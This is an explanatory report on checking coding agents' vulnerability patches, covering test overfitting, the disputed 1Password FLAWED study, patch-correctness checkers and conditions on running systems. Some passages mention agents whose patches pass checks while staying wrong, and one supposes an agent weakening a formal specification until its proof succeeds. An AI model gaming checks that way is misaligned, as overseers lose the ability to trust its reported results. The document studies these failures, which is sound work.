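In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning team repeated the laboratory test with newer models. They ran each of ten combinations of agent and model once on each of the 63 vulnerabilities, with up to three attempts, and read the resulting patches by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 vulnerabilities correctly, up from 33 in the earlier experiment. About 20% of their passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination.

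In all, 145 patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. The most common problem, with 55 cases, was a change to normal behaviour. For example, several agents added a needed check for a missing value but also made the function return early, which skipped the rest of its work. In 38 cases, the patch suppressed the symptom and left the cause, and in 28 the guard was too weak. (A patch could have more than one problem.)

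Human developers make such mistakes too. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey of vulnerability repair, cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective. Of all the patches, 7% didn't fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introduced a new one. The best agents' 20% isn't directly comparable, because it counts changes to normal behaviour and nobody had reviewed those patches before the count.

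### Whether the reference rejects valid alternatives

A developer's test reflects one group's decisions. If a function could reasonably answer a bad request with either an error or an empty list, and the developers chose the error, a patch that returns the list will fail their test. Le and colleagues accept that some of their tests may be too narrow, and treat the pass rate as a lower limit on patch quality.

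Valid alternative repairs could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 101 crashes, and 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. If half of the 33 were valid alternatives, about one in six of the crash-stopping patches would still be wrong. Reviewers of the AI Cyber Challenge patches could also accept a repair that differed from the official one, but they still rejected at least a fifth of the patches that had passed, and they disagreed about only four.

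PatchBench reduces the problem by comparing the program's outputs and ignoring how the code produces them. Wu and colleagues point out that a reference patch can also introduce incidental changes, which would make a correct patch look wrong. Shen and colleagues removed such changes from their reference patches. They then read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, and none had fixed the vulnerability. Meta used a stricter comparison that also examined values inside the running program. Experts agreed with all 32 of its rejections, but the sample contained only five correct patches, too few to show how often the method would reject a correct patch.

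The developers' fix can be wrong. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examined faults that let users reach data or functions they have no right to. The official patch for one of them, CVE-2022-4684, put the check in the wrong place and did not block the known attack. Some patches written by language models blocked it and also passed the functional tests. For another vulnerability, in the data-processing software InLong, some of the models' patches also closed a previously unknown second route to the same fault. A test modelled on official patches like these could accept a wrong repair or reject a better one.

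A loop that repairs a new vulnerability has no developers' fix to compare its patch with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on benign inputs, but they acknowledge that this is weaker because a correct patch sometimes has to change the output. In the mruby case, when the first argument is an array, the vulnerable version and the version with the agent's patch both silently use the wrong values. The comparison would therefore miss this error and flag the developers' correct fix as a side effect.

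## A disputed study of AI patches for complex vulnerabilities

Researchers can also avoid memorized fixes by testing models on vulnerabilities that became public only weeks earlier. The password manager company 1Password did this in the first study from its research group, Off-by-1 Labs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet concluded that two leading models rarely repaired such vulnerabilities completely. F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

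The paper appeared in August 2026 and got wide press coverage. Other security researchers then criticized it sharply. They found real faults in its prompts and grading, and objected that it had no comparison with human developers. But the grading errors they documented mostly made the models look better than they were.

### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 patches

The researchers chose serious flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI. The oldest became public on 26 March 2026 and the newest on 12 May. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet told Bressers (2026) that each flaw had to be less than two months old.

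The two models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at their default effort settings. Each worked in three modes: making a single attempt, revising its patch with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, varying how much information they gave the model and whether it was correct. Each model produced 20 patches for every combination of mode and prompt, or 540 per vulnerability, and the two models produced 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

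According to *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 1Password's summary of the study, 26.0% of these patches closed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. So 44% of the patches that closed the vulnerability without opening another had a side effect on the program's behaviour.

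The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. 山下 (Yamashita, 2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, a report for the Japanese news site ITmedia, writes that 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one, so about 2% did both.

These percentages combine the three modes, so they can't show how much the validator helped. There is some reason to think it helped only a little. The agents could check their work with a script that reproduced the flaw, and Yamashita reports that they tended to block only the route the script used, missing a neighbouring route to the same flaw. A validator that reruns the script would pass such a patch.

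The researchers considered more than a third of the patches counted as complete fixes fragile, because these patches blocked the path to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, for example, text from a user could reach an evaluator that runs it as code. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the text, which stops the known attack but perhaps not one written differently. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted version. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page, 17% of the patches fixed the vulnerability robustly. That is roughly two-thirds of the 26.0%, so the 17% figure probably excludes patches that changed behaviour.

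### How the models graded the patches

Both models also graded each patch, and the model that had written it did so in a new session with a separate prompt. The researchers averaged the two results with equal weight because the models differed in how they graded their own work. A patch that one model called clean and the other called a failure in effect counted half towards each group. Averaging can even out differences in grading, but it can't correct a mistake that both models make.

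In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on his security blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer concentrates on the grading. He points out that, by the paper's own account, the automatic grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. With five possible grades, some of these disagreements may have been small, such as whether a complete fix had changed behaviour. The figure also doesn't show whether the automatic grades were too harsh or too generous.

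Two cases that Ottenheimer takes from the paper are more informative. The first official fix for the Linux vulnerability Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a count or boundary that is wrong by one), which the maintainers corrected in the next change. The graders used the first version as their reference, so a patch that repeated the error matched it. A direct comparison with the corrected code showed that 129 of 400 GPT-5.5 patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches repeated the error. The graders noticed it in 24 of these 248 patches. If the error counts as a new vulnerability, the 224 patches they missed would raise the share of patches with one from 4.5% to about 8%.

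The Chrome vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. About 40% of the patches that followed the right overall design only moved this fault into a callback, a function that runs later. The graders marked many of these patches as clean fixes.

Ottenheimer calls the 26.0% figure false, and it probably is inaccurate. But both of these errors inflate it, so correcting them would make the models' record worse. The graders may have made the opposite error on the other four vulnerabilities, for instance by rejecting a good repair because it didn't resemble the official one, but Ottenheimer gives no examples of that.

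Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects to the study's scholarship. The study claimed there was very little prior work and cited only 19 sources, omitting Meta's AutoPatchBench, and its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. Hussain also found arithmetic errors and called for a correction or retraction. These are fair complaints about a paper presented as rigorous research, but they don't establish the correct percentages.

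### Prompts with the wrong fix

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, published its own critique in September 2026. Wheeler summarizes the main objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agent to apply a wrong fix, others forbade it to run tests, and the models never ran at their highest reasoning setting.

Yamashita reports that the models produced a clean fix in 24.7% of attempts when the prompt suggested no fix, and in only 7.4% when it included a plausible but wrong one. In some runs, the model followed the wrong suggestion even though its own tool calls had turned up evidence against it.

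Results from misleading prompts are useful because real bug reports often contain a mistaken diagnosis, but they measure something different from how well the models can repair a flaw. Because the 26.0% combines both kinds of result, it depends partly on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to write.

However, misleading information accounts for only a small part of the low score. According to 1Password, the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompts contained only vetted, correct information and fell to 15% when they were wrong about the cause or the fix. Ottenheimer quotes a much larger fall, from 65.0% to 15.2%, but 65.0% is hard to reconcile with 1Password's 31%.

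The other two objections are harder to answer from the published percentages. Coding agents normally run tests, and an agent forbidden to run them loses the feedback it needs to correct its patches. The 31% comes from models at default effort, and some of their prompts may have forbidden testing, so an agent with more effort and access to tests might have done considerably better.

### One blocked exploit or a complete repair

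After excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) stopped the exploit supplied with the vulnerability. The two groups measured different things, which is why this result seems to contradict 1Password's.

| What counts as success | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% of 3,067 |
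| The vulnerability is closed and there is no new one | 46.1% of 6,080 |
| The program's other behaviour is also unchanged | 26.0% of 6,080 |
| The repair is also robust | About 17% of 6,080 |

As Wheeler notes, Trail of Bits itself warns that 86% is far too generous a measure of repair, because blocking one exploit doesn't close every path to the flaw. The 3,067 patches are only about half of those that 1Password graded. If they are typical of the rest, at most 54% of the patches that stop the exploit are complete fixes without a new vulnerability, and at most 30% also leave other behaviour unchanged. A loop that accepted a patch as soon as the exploit stopped working would therefore release mostly faulty patches.

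That conclusion depends on unreliable graders. But PatchBench, which ran the patched programs instead of using a model to judge them, also found that far more patches stopped the crash than passed every check.

1Password has used two standards of success. In the original paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected more than 30% of patches to leave the vulnerability open or add a new one. The revised summary states the hypothesis as a success rate above 67% and requires a successful patch to leave behaviour unchanged as well. A patch that fixes the vulnerability but rejects some valid inputs fails only the second standard. Press coverage was also inconsistent. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a 47% success rate, close to the second row of the table.

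The right standard depends on how the patch will be used. Someone facing an imminent attack may accept a patch that refuses a few valid requests. For a permanent repair, developers need patches that meet at least the third row's standard, and a way to recognize them. An attempt with validation cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude, so at a 26% success rate, a clean fix costs only about $8 to $11 in model fees. But Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch usually understands it well enough to write one. If that is right, most of the cost is in the review, and automatic graders that agree with people two times in three can't yet replace it.

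### The missing human baseline

The study does not measure how often people fix the same vulnerabilities cleanly. Ottenheimer writes that its only comparison is the authors' remark that, in their experience, developers have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance. Without a baseline, it is unclear whether 26.0% is far below what an engineer achieves in a first draft.

Ottenheimer adds that the first human fix was defective in both projects where readers can check it from the paper. One defect was the kernel's off-by-one error. The other was in the web server freenginx, whose maintainers replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own version, which had a flaw that let a client crash the server. He calls this a human success rate of zero for two, but a rate can't be estimated from two cases that drew attention because something had gone wrong.

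The Trail of Bits patch came from Patch the Planet, a programme in which the consultancy works with OpenAI to find and fix faults in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports 64 proposed changes in the first week, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Many of the changes added tests or tools rather than repairing a vulnerability, and a maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a change was correct. Mierczuk and colleagues used two patches from the programme as a case study in the limits of AI patching.

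Trail of Bits had two reasons to dispute the study, since it criticized the consultancy's own work and a model made by its partner. 1Password also has an interest, as a security company launching a research group. Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits, says all three authors came to 1Password from there. He also faults the paper for attributing Patch the Planet to Trail of Bits engineers alone, when the companies Calif and HackerOne also took part.

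In a pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working alone, without AI, succeeded in seven of 16 attempts. Two attempts produced what the researchers call a fake fix, and five ran out of time. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%, and the vulnerabilities were not the ones in FLAWED.

### 1Password's reply and what a rerun would need

1Password revised the paper and its summary in October 2026 but kept the 26.0% figure. The new title, which Yamashita cites, adds the words "complex, novel vulnerabilities", which limits the claim to the kind the researchers tested. 1Password defends the default settings, cost limits and faulty prompts as constraints that developers plausibly face, but concedes that they may have limited the agents' performance. The revised summary adds no human baseline and doesn't mention the error in the kernel reference.

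Part of the dispute could be settled without any new patches, because 1Password has published all 6,480 along with its software. An independent group could attack each patched program through every known route to the flaw, and compare its output on ordinary inputs with that of a corrected official fix. People who know the code could then review a random sample without seeing the models' grades. These checks would measure both the share of exploits blocked and the share of complete repairs for the same set of patches. They would also follow Anthropic's advice to 1Password to verify patches by running them and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

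Resolving the objections to the prompts would require new patches. Researchers would have to report results separately for prompts with correct, missing and wrong information, let the agents run tests, and try higher effort settings. They would also need to compare the three modes on the same prompts to isolate the effect of the validator. The vulnerabilities would have to be new too, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer leading models and newer ones may have been trained on the fixes from spring 2026.

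A study like this should also cover many more vulnerabilities. Success rates varied widely among the six tested, and a single vulnerability that the models always or never fix can move the average by up to 17 percentage points. At the original prices, 6,480 attempts cost about $16,000 in model fees. For the same money, researchers could collect 108 patches for each of 60 vulnerabilities, including some simple ones.

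The human baseline would take the most work, because engineers who know each project would have to write patches from the same reports without seeing the official fix. The graders shouldn't know which patches came from people. An easier substitute is to track the first official fix for each vulnerability for some months and count how many need correcting. Those fixes have usually passed a maintainer's review, so they should be compared with AI patches that a maintainer has also reviewed and accepted.

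## Experiments on stronger checks: what they catch and what they wrongly reject

Checks that run the patched program don't depend on a model's opinion, unlike the grades in 1Password's study, but they still need an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the program's behavior is correct. Some take the expected results from the developers' fix, so they work only for bugs that someone has already fixed. Others need only the faulty program and its tests, so a repair loop could use them on a new bug. Any of these checks can reject a correct patch, so experiments have to count both the correct patches rejected and the wrong patches caught.

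### Searching for inputs that expose a change

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) introduced DiffTGen, which searches for inputs that reveal what a patch to a Java program has changed. One example is a function that converts text to true or false. The word "yes", in any mix of upper and lower case, gives true. The text "tru" should give false, but it made the function crash. A repair tool stopped the crash by replacing a condition, and the patched function passed its tests.

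DiffTGen examined this patch in four steps:

1. It added a marker to the patched program that runs only when the new condition sends the program down a different path from the old one.
2. The test generator EvoSuite searched for inputs that reach the marker and found "@es".
3. DiffTGen ran both versions on "@es". The faulty version returned false, and the patched version returned true.
4. The developers' fixed version served as the oracle. It returned false, so the patch was wrong.

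The new condition had removed the check on the first letter, so any three characters ending in "es" now counted as "yes".

Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. Ten clearly matched the developers' fixes, and the other 79 were suspect. DiffTGen proved 39 of the 79 wrong and rejected none of the ten correct ones, taking about seven minutes per patch. In 34 of the 39 cases, the patch had broken something that worked before. The other 40 suspect patches may still be wrong, because DiffTGen's search for useful test inputs often failed. For 17 of the 89 patches, no generated input reached the change, and for another 11 the inputs that reached it made no visible difference. Thirty one-minute searches exposed 39 wrong patches, while a single 30-minute search exposed only 27.

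*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) applies the same idea to 638 patches, using random tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix. According to Wu and colleagues, the generated tests caught 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled as overfitting, while DiffTGen caught 143. The two methods differ in several ways, including what they count as a difference. In two cases outside the 381, the program ran out of memory, so DiffTGen had no values to compare, but the newer method could flag the failure itself.

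In this experiment, the method cast doubt on 16 of the 257 labels that marked patches as correct, as mentioned earlier. Ten of those labels were wrong. The other six were false alarms, partly because the generator tried inputs that the function was never meant to accept, and partly because the developers' fix had quirks or optimizations. So the method wrongly rejected six of about 247 correct patches, or 2.4%.

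Different test generators find different faults. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, DiffTGen exposed faults in 27 of 189 patches and the random tester Randoop exposed faults in 31. Only seven patches were in both groups, so the two tools together caught 51.

A new bug has no fixed version to show which behavior is correct. Xin and Reiss suggest that a person could decide instead, but leave that for later research. This might not take long, since a developer can decide whether "@es" should count as true without reading the patch.

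### Comparing how the program runs

In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to judge patches without a fixed version of the program for comparison. They assumed that a correct patch hardly changes how the program runs on tests it already passed, but clearly changes how it runs on the test it failed. Their method, PATCH-SIM, checks whether a patch fits this pattern.

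In one example, a charting library crashed when it drew a chart with no data. A repair tool made the drawing function return immediately, so it no longer drew anything. The tests still passed because they checked only that drawing caused no error. PATCH-SIM compares which statements a test runs before and after the patch. In a test that already passed before the repair, the drawing code no longer ran, which is evidence against the patch.

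To measure the change, PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements before and after the patch and finds the longest series that occurs in both in the same order. The distance between the runs is

1 − (length of the shared series / length of the longer run)

If one run has ten statements, the other has eight, and they share seven in the same order, the distance is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least the average distance for the failing tests. The average distance for correct patches was 0.02 on passing tests and 0.19 on failing tests, compared with 0.25 and 0.33 for wrong patches.

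PATCH-SIM can also use new inputs whose correct results are unknown. It runs each one on the faulty program and finds the existing test whose run is most similar. If that test passes, PATCH-SIM treats the new input as a passing test too.

On 139 patches from older Java tools, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. Without the new inputs, it still rejected 54. It checked most patches in five to ten minutes.

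PATCH-SIM's perfect record on correct patches did not hold when Xiong and colleagues tested it on 194 patches by human developers in the same study. It rejected 16 of them (8.2%). Six had greatly changed the program's behaviour on passing tests. The other ten had barely changed the behaviour but produced it in a different way, for example by calling another method that does the same job. Repair tools of that time mostly made one-line edits, so they rarely restructured code as these developers had, but current agents often do. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), an outside re-examination, calls the approach promising but criticizes the choice of test data and asks for broader experiments.

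### Looking for new crashes and memory errors

Like the crash replays for security patches, a check for new crashes and memory errors needs no expected results. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents such a check for C programs, called Opad. A fuzzer alters the inputs of the project's existing tests to make between 452 and 31,904 new inputs per bug. Opad runs the faulty and patched programs on these inputs and uses Valgrind to count memory errors and leaks (memory that the program reserves and never releases).

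A faulty program may contain bugs that the patch wasn't meant to fix, so Opad rejects a patch only if some test does worse than before.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches from GenProg, Kali and two related tools, a higher share than PATCH-SIM rejected, but 248 of the 321 were for a single bug in the image library libtiff. For the other bugs, Opad rejected 73 of 179 wrong patches, or 41%.

Opad also rejected the correct patch for that libtiff bug. The faulty version stopped early, while the correct patch let the program continue to an outdated internal check, which failed. Yang and colleagues reported the outdated check, and libtiff's developers fixed it. The rejection helped the project, but it would have made a repair loop discard the correct patch.

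Yang and colleagues also built Opad into the search of the repair tool SPR, which had correctly repaired 11 bugs on its own. With the crash check, it repaired one more, another libtiff bug, which required making a condition slightly stricter. SPR reached 13 wrong patches before the correct one, including one that disabled the code for damaged images altogether. Fuzzed images exposed all 13, and SPR went on to the correct patch. With the memory checks also switched on, Opad rejected SPR's correct patches for two PHP bugs and the total fell from 12 to ten, so the reported gain of one bug holds only for the crash check.

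The method also depends on the programming language. Java prevents most memory errors. When Xiong and colleagues applied the same rule to their Java patches, it caught none of the 110 wrong ones with up to 20 tests per patch, and three with up to 50. Even in C, the method is limited more by its oracle, which determines whether a test passes, than by its test inputs. Yang and colleagues estimate that for some bugs, up to 40% of the generated tests might catch more wrong patches if they could also check ordinary output.

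### Attacking a test suite with wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* applies these ideas to SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' fix as the reference. A language model writes new tests for each issue, then adds more for nearby lines that no test has reached. Next, it writes small variants of the developers' fix that behave wrongly but still pass the original tests. For each variant that also passes the enlarged test suite, the model writes another test.

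In one task, a file reader had to accept "NO", in any capitalization, as a sign of missing data. A variant accepted only "NO" and "no". The existing tests used only those two spellings, so only a test with "No" or "nO" could expose the error.

Tests aimed at wrong variants caught passing patches in more additional tasks than tests written for extra coverage. The model's first set of tests caught at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the remaining lines raised this to 198, and adding the tests aimed at wrong variants raised it to 251.

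Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 submissions that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In Django, for example, a "Save as new" button should appear for users who have permission to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change records, and no original test covered a user who had only permission to add them.

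A model that writes tests while looking at the developers' fix can easily copy its incidental details. In a task for the testing tool pytest, the developers' fix shortened some displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required this limit, although the issue doesn't mention it. Human reviewers read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found such requirements in 53, and corrected those tests before the final count. *SWE-ABS* reports this as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected submissions to 1,683, so 23% of the rejections come from tasks whose tests had needed correction by hand.

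Some mistakes seem to remain after the correction. Of the 60 Django patches in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that had failed these tests, eight were correct. If the same share applied to all 2,184 rejections, about 290 would be mistaken, and 17% of the passing submissions would still be wrong.

The procedure costs $2.50 and takes 18.5 minutes per task, not counting the work of the people who read the tests. Because it starts from the developers' fix, it can improve a benchmark but can't check a fix for a new bug.

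### Adding tests after the search or during it

If the patches already exist, adding a test can rule out more of them but can't let in any that failed the old tests, because those tests still apply. This is true even if the new test has a wrong expected result, though such a test may reject a correct patch.

New tests added during the search also change which patches the tool writes next. This can help, as it did with SPR's additional libtiff repair. Xin and Reiss gave DiffTGen's new tests to the repair tools that had produced the 39 exposed patches. In 36 cases the tools then found no patch, which is usually better than a wrong fix, and in 33 of these they could not have produced a correct one. In another case, the tool found four correct patches.

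Extra tests can also leave too little time to find a correct patch. Suppose 1% of an agent's candidates for a hard fault are correct, and the loop has eight hours. If the tests take one minute, it can try 480 candidates and has a 99% chance of trying at least one correct patch. If they take 24 minutes, the average for the full suites of SWE-bench projects, it can try only 20, and the chance falls to 18%. Wu and colleagues report that larger test suites reduced the number of correct repairs within a time limit in experiments by Zemín and colleagues. A loop avoids most of this loss by running the slow tests only on candidates that have passed the quick ones.

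### Tests generated from the faulty program

A loop can easily make regression tests by running the existing program on new inputs and recording the outputs as the expected results. Most of these tests are useful because most of what the program does is correct, but the others record the fault as expected behavior.

In the earlier example of a shop with free delivery on orders over €50, a bug charges every customer for delivery. The reproduction test says that an order of €60 should have free delivery. A generator that runs the faulty program might add these three tests:

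| Order | Recorded result | Effect on the repair |
|---|---|---|
| €30 | Delivery charged | Correct, and rejects a patch that makes every delivery free |
| €60 | Delivery charged | Wrong, and contradicts the reproduction test |
| €80 | Delivery charged | Wrong, but contradicts no existing test |

UnsatGuided looks for such contradictions. It works with Nopol, a repair tool that turns tests into logical constraints and searches for a condition that satisfies them all. UnsatGuided discards any generated test that contradicts the existing tests. It would drop the test for €60 but could keep the one for €80. Nopol might then produce a patch that gives free delivery only on orders of exactly €60. This patch would pass every remaining test, while the correct rule would fail the one for €80.

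Tests taken from a faulty program are good at preserving behaviour, but they don't show which behaviour needs to change. The published results fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues report that UnsatGuided reduced new regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Where the original patch had only partly fixed the bug, it improved two repairs and made two worse.

### How the checks perform on new kinds of patch

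A check that works on one tool's patches may do much worse on another's. Wu and colleagues describe a reassessment of nine checkers on 1,988 patches from the Java repair tool PraPR, of which only 83 were correct. Several checkers, including PATCH-SIM, did worse on these patches.

Williams and colleagues compared patches from ten older repair tools with those from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. They tested checkers including Invalidator, which runs extra tests, and LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model to classify patches. The table's last column gives t/f, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct. A factor of 1 means a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

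| Check | Source of the patches | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches kept | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH-SIM | Older tools, original study | 56% | 100% (29 of 29) | × 2.3 |
| PATCH-SIM | PraPR | 43% | 70% (7 of 10) | × 1.2 |
| Invalidator | Ten older tools | 35% | 92% | × 1.4 |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 12% | 89% | × 1.0 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Ten older tools | 87% | 45% | × 3.5 |
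| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 77% | 37% | × 1.6 |

All three checks lost most of their value on the newer patches. Another tool, which judges how natural a patch's code looks, caught 49% of the older tools' wrong patches but only 23% of RepairLLaMA's. Williams and colleagues suggest that language models write more natural code even when it is wrong. Agents now make longer changes across several files, so these percentages don't apply to them. A team would have to measure a checker again on its own agent's patches.

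Accuracy on individual patches also doesn't show whether the bug still gets fixed. LLM4PatchCorrect looks best in the table, but it rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs that had one. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Oh in which ten repair tools ranked a correct patch first in 176 cases. Filtering with PATCH-SIM reduced this to 127. Song and Oh's own filter raised it to 185 and reduced the number of patches a developer had to read from 609 to 537, so filtering doesn't have to mean fewer repairs.

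Williams and colleagues found that picking patches at random matched or beat each of five checkers on 71% to 96% of the bugs, judged by how many patches a developer would have to read. The comparison favors random picking, because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch the checker kept before reaching a correct one, while random picking needs only a 95% chance of finding a correct one. For a bug with eight correct and 21 wrong patches, random picking meant reading eight patches. A checker that removed nothing would be counted as requiring 22, even though the developer would have the same patches to choose from. Still, the result shows that filtering helps little when a bug has only two or three candidate patches. The slowest checker, Invalidator, took three to five minutes per patch, and a developer could perhaps have read a short patch in that time.

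### Speed, memory use and security warnings

Opad checks one aspect of a patch's resource use by counting leaked memory, with the faulty program as the baseline. Speed is harder to compare because timings vary from run to run. If a program's running time has a standard deviation of 5%, the usual statistical rule gives about four runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown, and about 400 runs of each for a 1% slowdown.

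The oracle for speed is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. A very strict tolerance can reject a correct patch that adds a missing size check, because the check takes time to run. But a patch that deletes a feature often makes the program faster, so it passes easily. The result also depends on the workload. A patch that empties mruby's method cache before every call would barely slow down a short script, and the slowdown would be noticeable only in a long-running program.

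For security, a loop can use static analysis, which examines code without running it and looks for dangerous patterns, such as text from a user that goes straight into a database command. It can flag such patterns even in code that no test runs. In principle, it could detect that GenProg's patches for libtiff removed an overflow check, even though every test passed. But static analysis tools raise many false alarms, and Yang and colleagues left them out of Opad because a false alarm can cause a correct patch to be rejected. A loop can reduce this problem by counting only warnings that were absent before the patch. Static analysis also can't check who is allowed to see which records unless someone has written that rule down.

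Xiong and colleagues tested a related static check, seven rules about a patch's form rather than its security. The rules flagged 27 of the 110 wrong patches and one correct patch. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of those 27, so the two together would have caught 76 of the 110. As with DiffTGen and Randoop, much of the benefit came from combining checks that test for different things.

### Proving that a patch is correct

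A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that no test generator finds. Someone states in a formal language what the code must do, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of the argument that the code does it. Language models can now write these proofs, which used to take specialists a long time. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A correct patch can still fail this check if the model doesn't find a proof.

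A useful proof would show that the patched program behaves like the old one on every input the fault doesn't affect, or that the new code has a particular property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. If the two versions behaved the same on every input, the patch would have fixed nothing.

PHP's range() function shows why even both statements together may not be enough. The defensive patch prevents the illegal memory access by throwing an error just before it. The function still returns what it did before on every call that doesn't pair a floating-point number with a string holding a digit. Both statements could therefore be true of the defensive patch, and it would pass a check that requires proving them. Rejecting it would require a third statement, that range(9.9, '0') returns ten numbers, which someone would have to take from the manual.

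The specification can also contain the same mistake as the code. An agent that misreads the free-delivery rule can write its misreading into both the patch and the specification, then validly prove that they match. A proof brings the false-acceptance rate to zero only for errors that the specification rules out. If the agent is allowed to edit the specification during the loop, it can also weaken it until the proof succeeds. A person should therefore review the specification before the search starts and keep it fixed.

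Most projects have no formal specification. Zemín and colleagues had one for each of their small programs and used it to search for inputs that break a patched version. A specification is a stronger oracle than a few examples, but failing to find such an input does not prove the patch correct. Wu and colleagues note that many repository tasks have no such oracle.

A proof also depends on assumptions about code outside what it covers, such as the compiler, the libraries and other services. An agent could prove that a repaired tax calculation is right for every order, but the shop could still fail to take payments because the patch now returns the amount as text and the payment service expects a number.

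## Integration checks and conditions on running systems

An agent that repairs a live service often changes things that unit tests don't cover. It might raise a connection limit, edit a database table or restart a process, and any of these can break a component whose code hasn't changed. Integration checks test the changed component together with the components it interacts with, usually before release. Environment predicates test the state of the running system before, during and after a repair.

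### Testing a component with its neighbours

Developers have three common ways to catch a mismatch between components before release, such as the tax amount that reaches the shop's payment service as text:

- **Contract tests.** The teams write down what the payment service expects, such as a number with two decimal places, and each side tests its own code against that. These tests are quick, but they cover only the expectations that somebody wrote down.
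- **A staging copy.** Developers run a full copy of the shop and place test orders. This can reveal expectations that nobody wrote down, but the copy usually has less data and traffic than the real shop, and often a dummy in place of the bank.
- **Dependants' test suites.** Before changing a shared library, its developers run the tests of the programs that use it. These tests reflect real use, but the developers can't run those of private programs.

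In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) show why a component's own tests aren't enough. They wrote plausible code changes that pass the service's unit tests but each contain a defect that causes a failure in the running system. Their benchmark tests how agents respond after such a failure, so it doesn't measure how many of the defects a contract test or a staging copy would have caught.

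### Writing conditions on a running system

An environment predicate combines an observation with a comparison, and usually a period of time. For a program that runs as several identical copies, called replicas, "every replica is healthy" might become "three replicas of the order service have answered every health check for the past five minutes". A missing measurement should count as a failure, because a crashed monitoring system also reports no errors.

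Predicates also differ in when they have to hold. These are examples for an agent that wants to restart part of an order service:

| Kind | When it must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Before the action | At least two other replicas are serving customers |
| Goal | After the repair | Memory use has stayed below 80% for ten minutes |
| Invariant | At all times, including during the repair | The warehouse has received every accepted order, or the order is still waiting |

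If a precondition is false, the agent shouldn't act. If the goal is still false afterwards, the repair hasn't worked. If an invariant becomes false, the repair may have done damage even if it reached its goal. Goals are the easiest to write, because the alert that started the repair already implies one. Preconditions and invariants are harder, because somebody has to think about what could go wrong.

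Each test scenario file in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) lists the conditions for a successful fix and, separately, the conditions that would count as damage outside the scope of the repair.

### A restart that loses orders

Suppose an order service confirms each order to the customer, then holds it in memory until it can send it to the warehouse. The connection to the warehouse breaks, 1,200 orders pile up, and an alert reports that memory is nearly full. An agent restarts all three replicas and checks the result:

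| Predicate | After the restart |
|---|---|
| The memory alert has cleared | True |
| All three replicas report healthy | True |
| Customers' requests succeed | True |

Every check passes even though the restart erased 1,200 confirmed orders, because no predicate refers to the queue. The connection is still broken, so new orders are piling up again.

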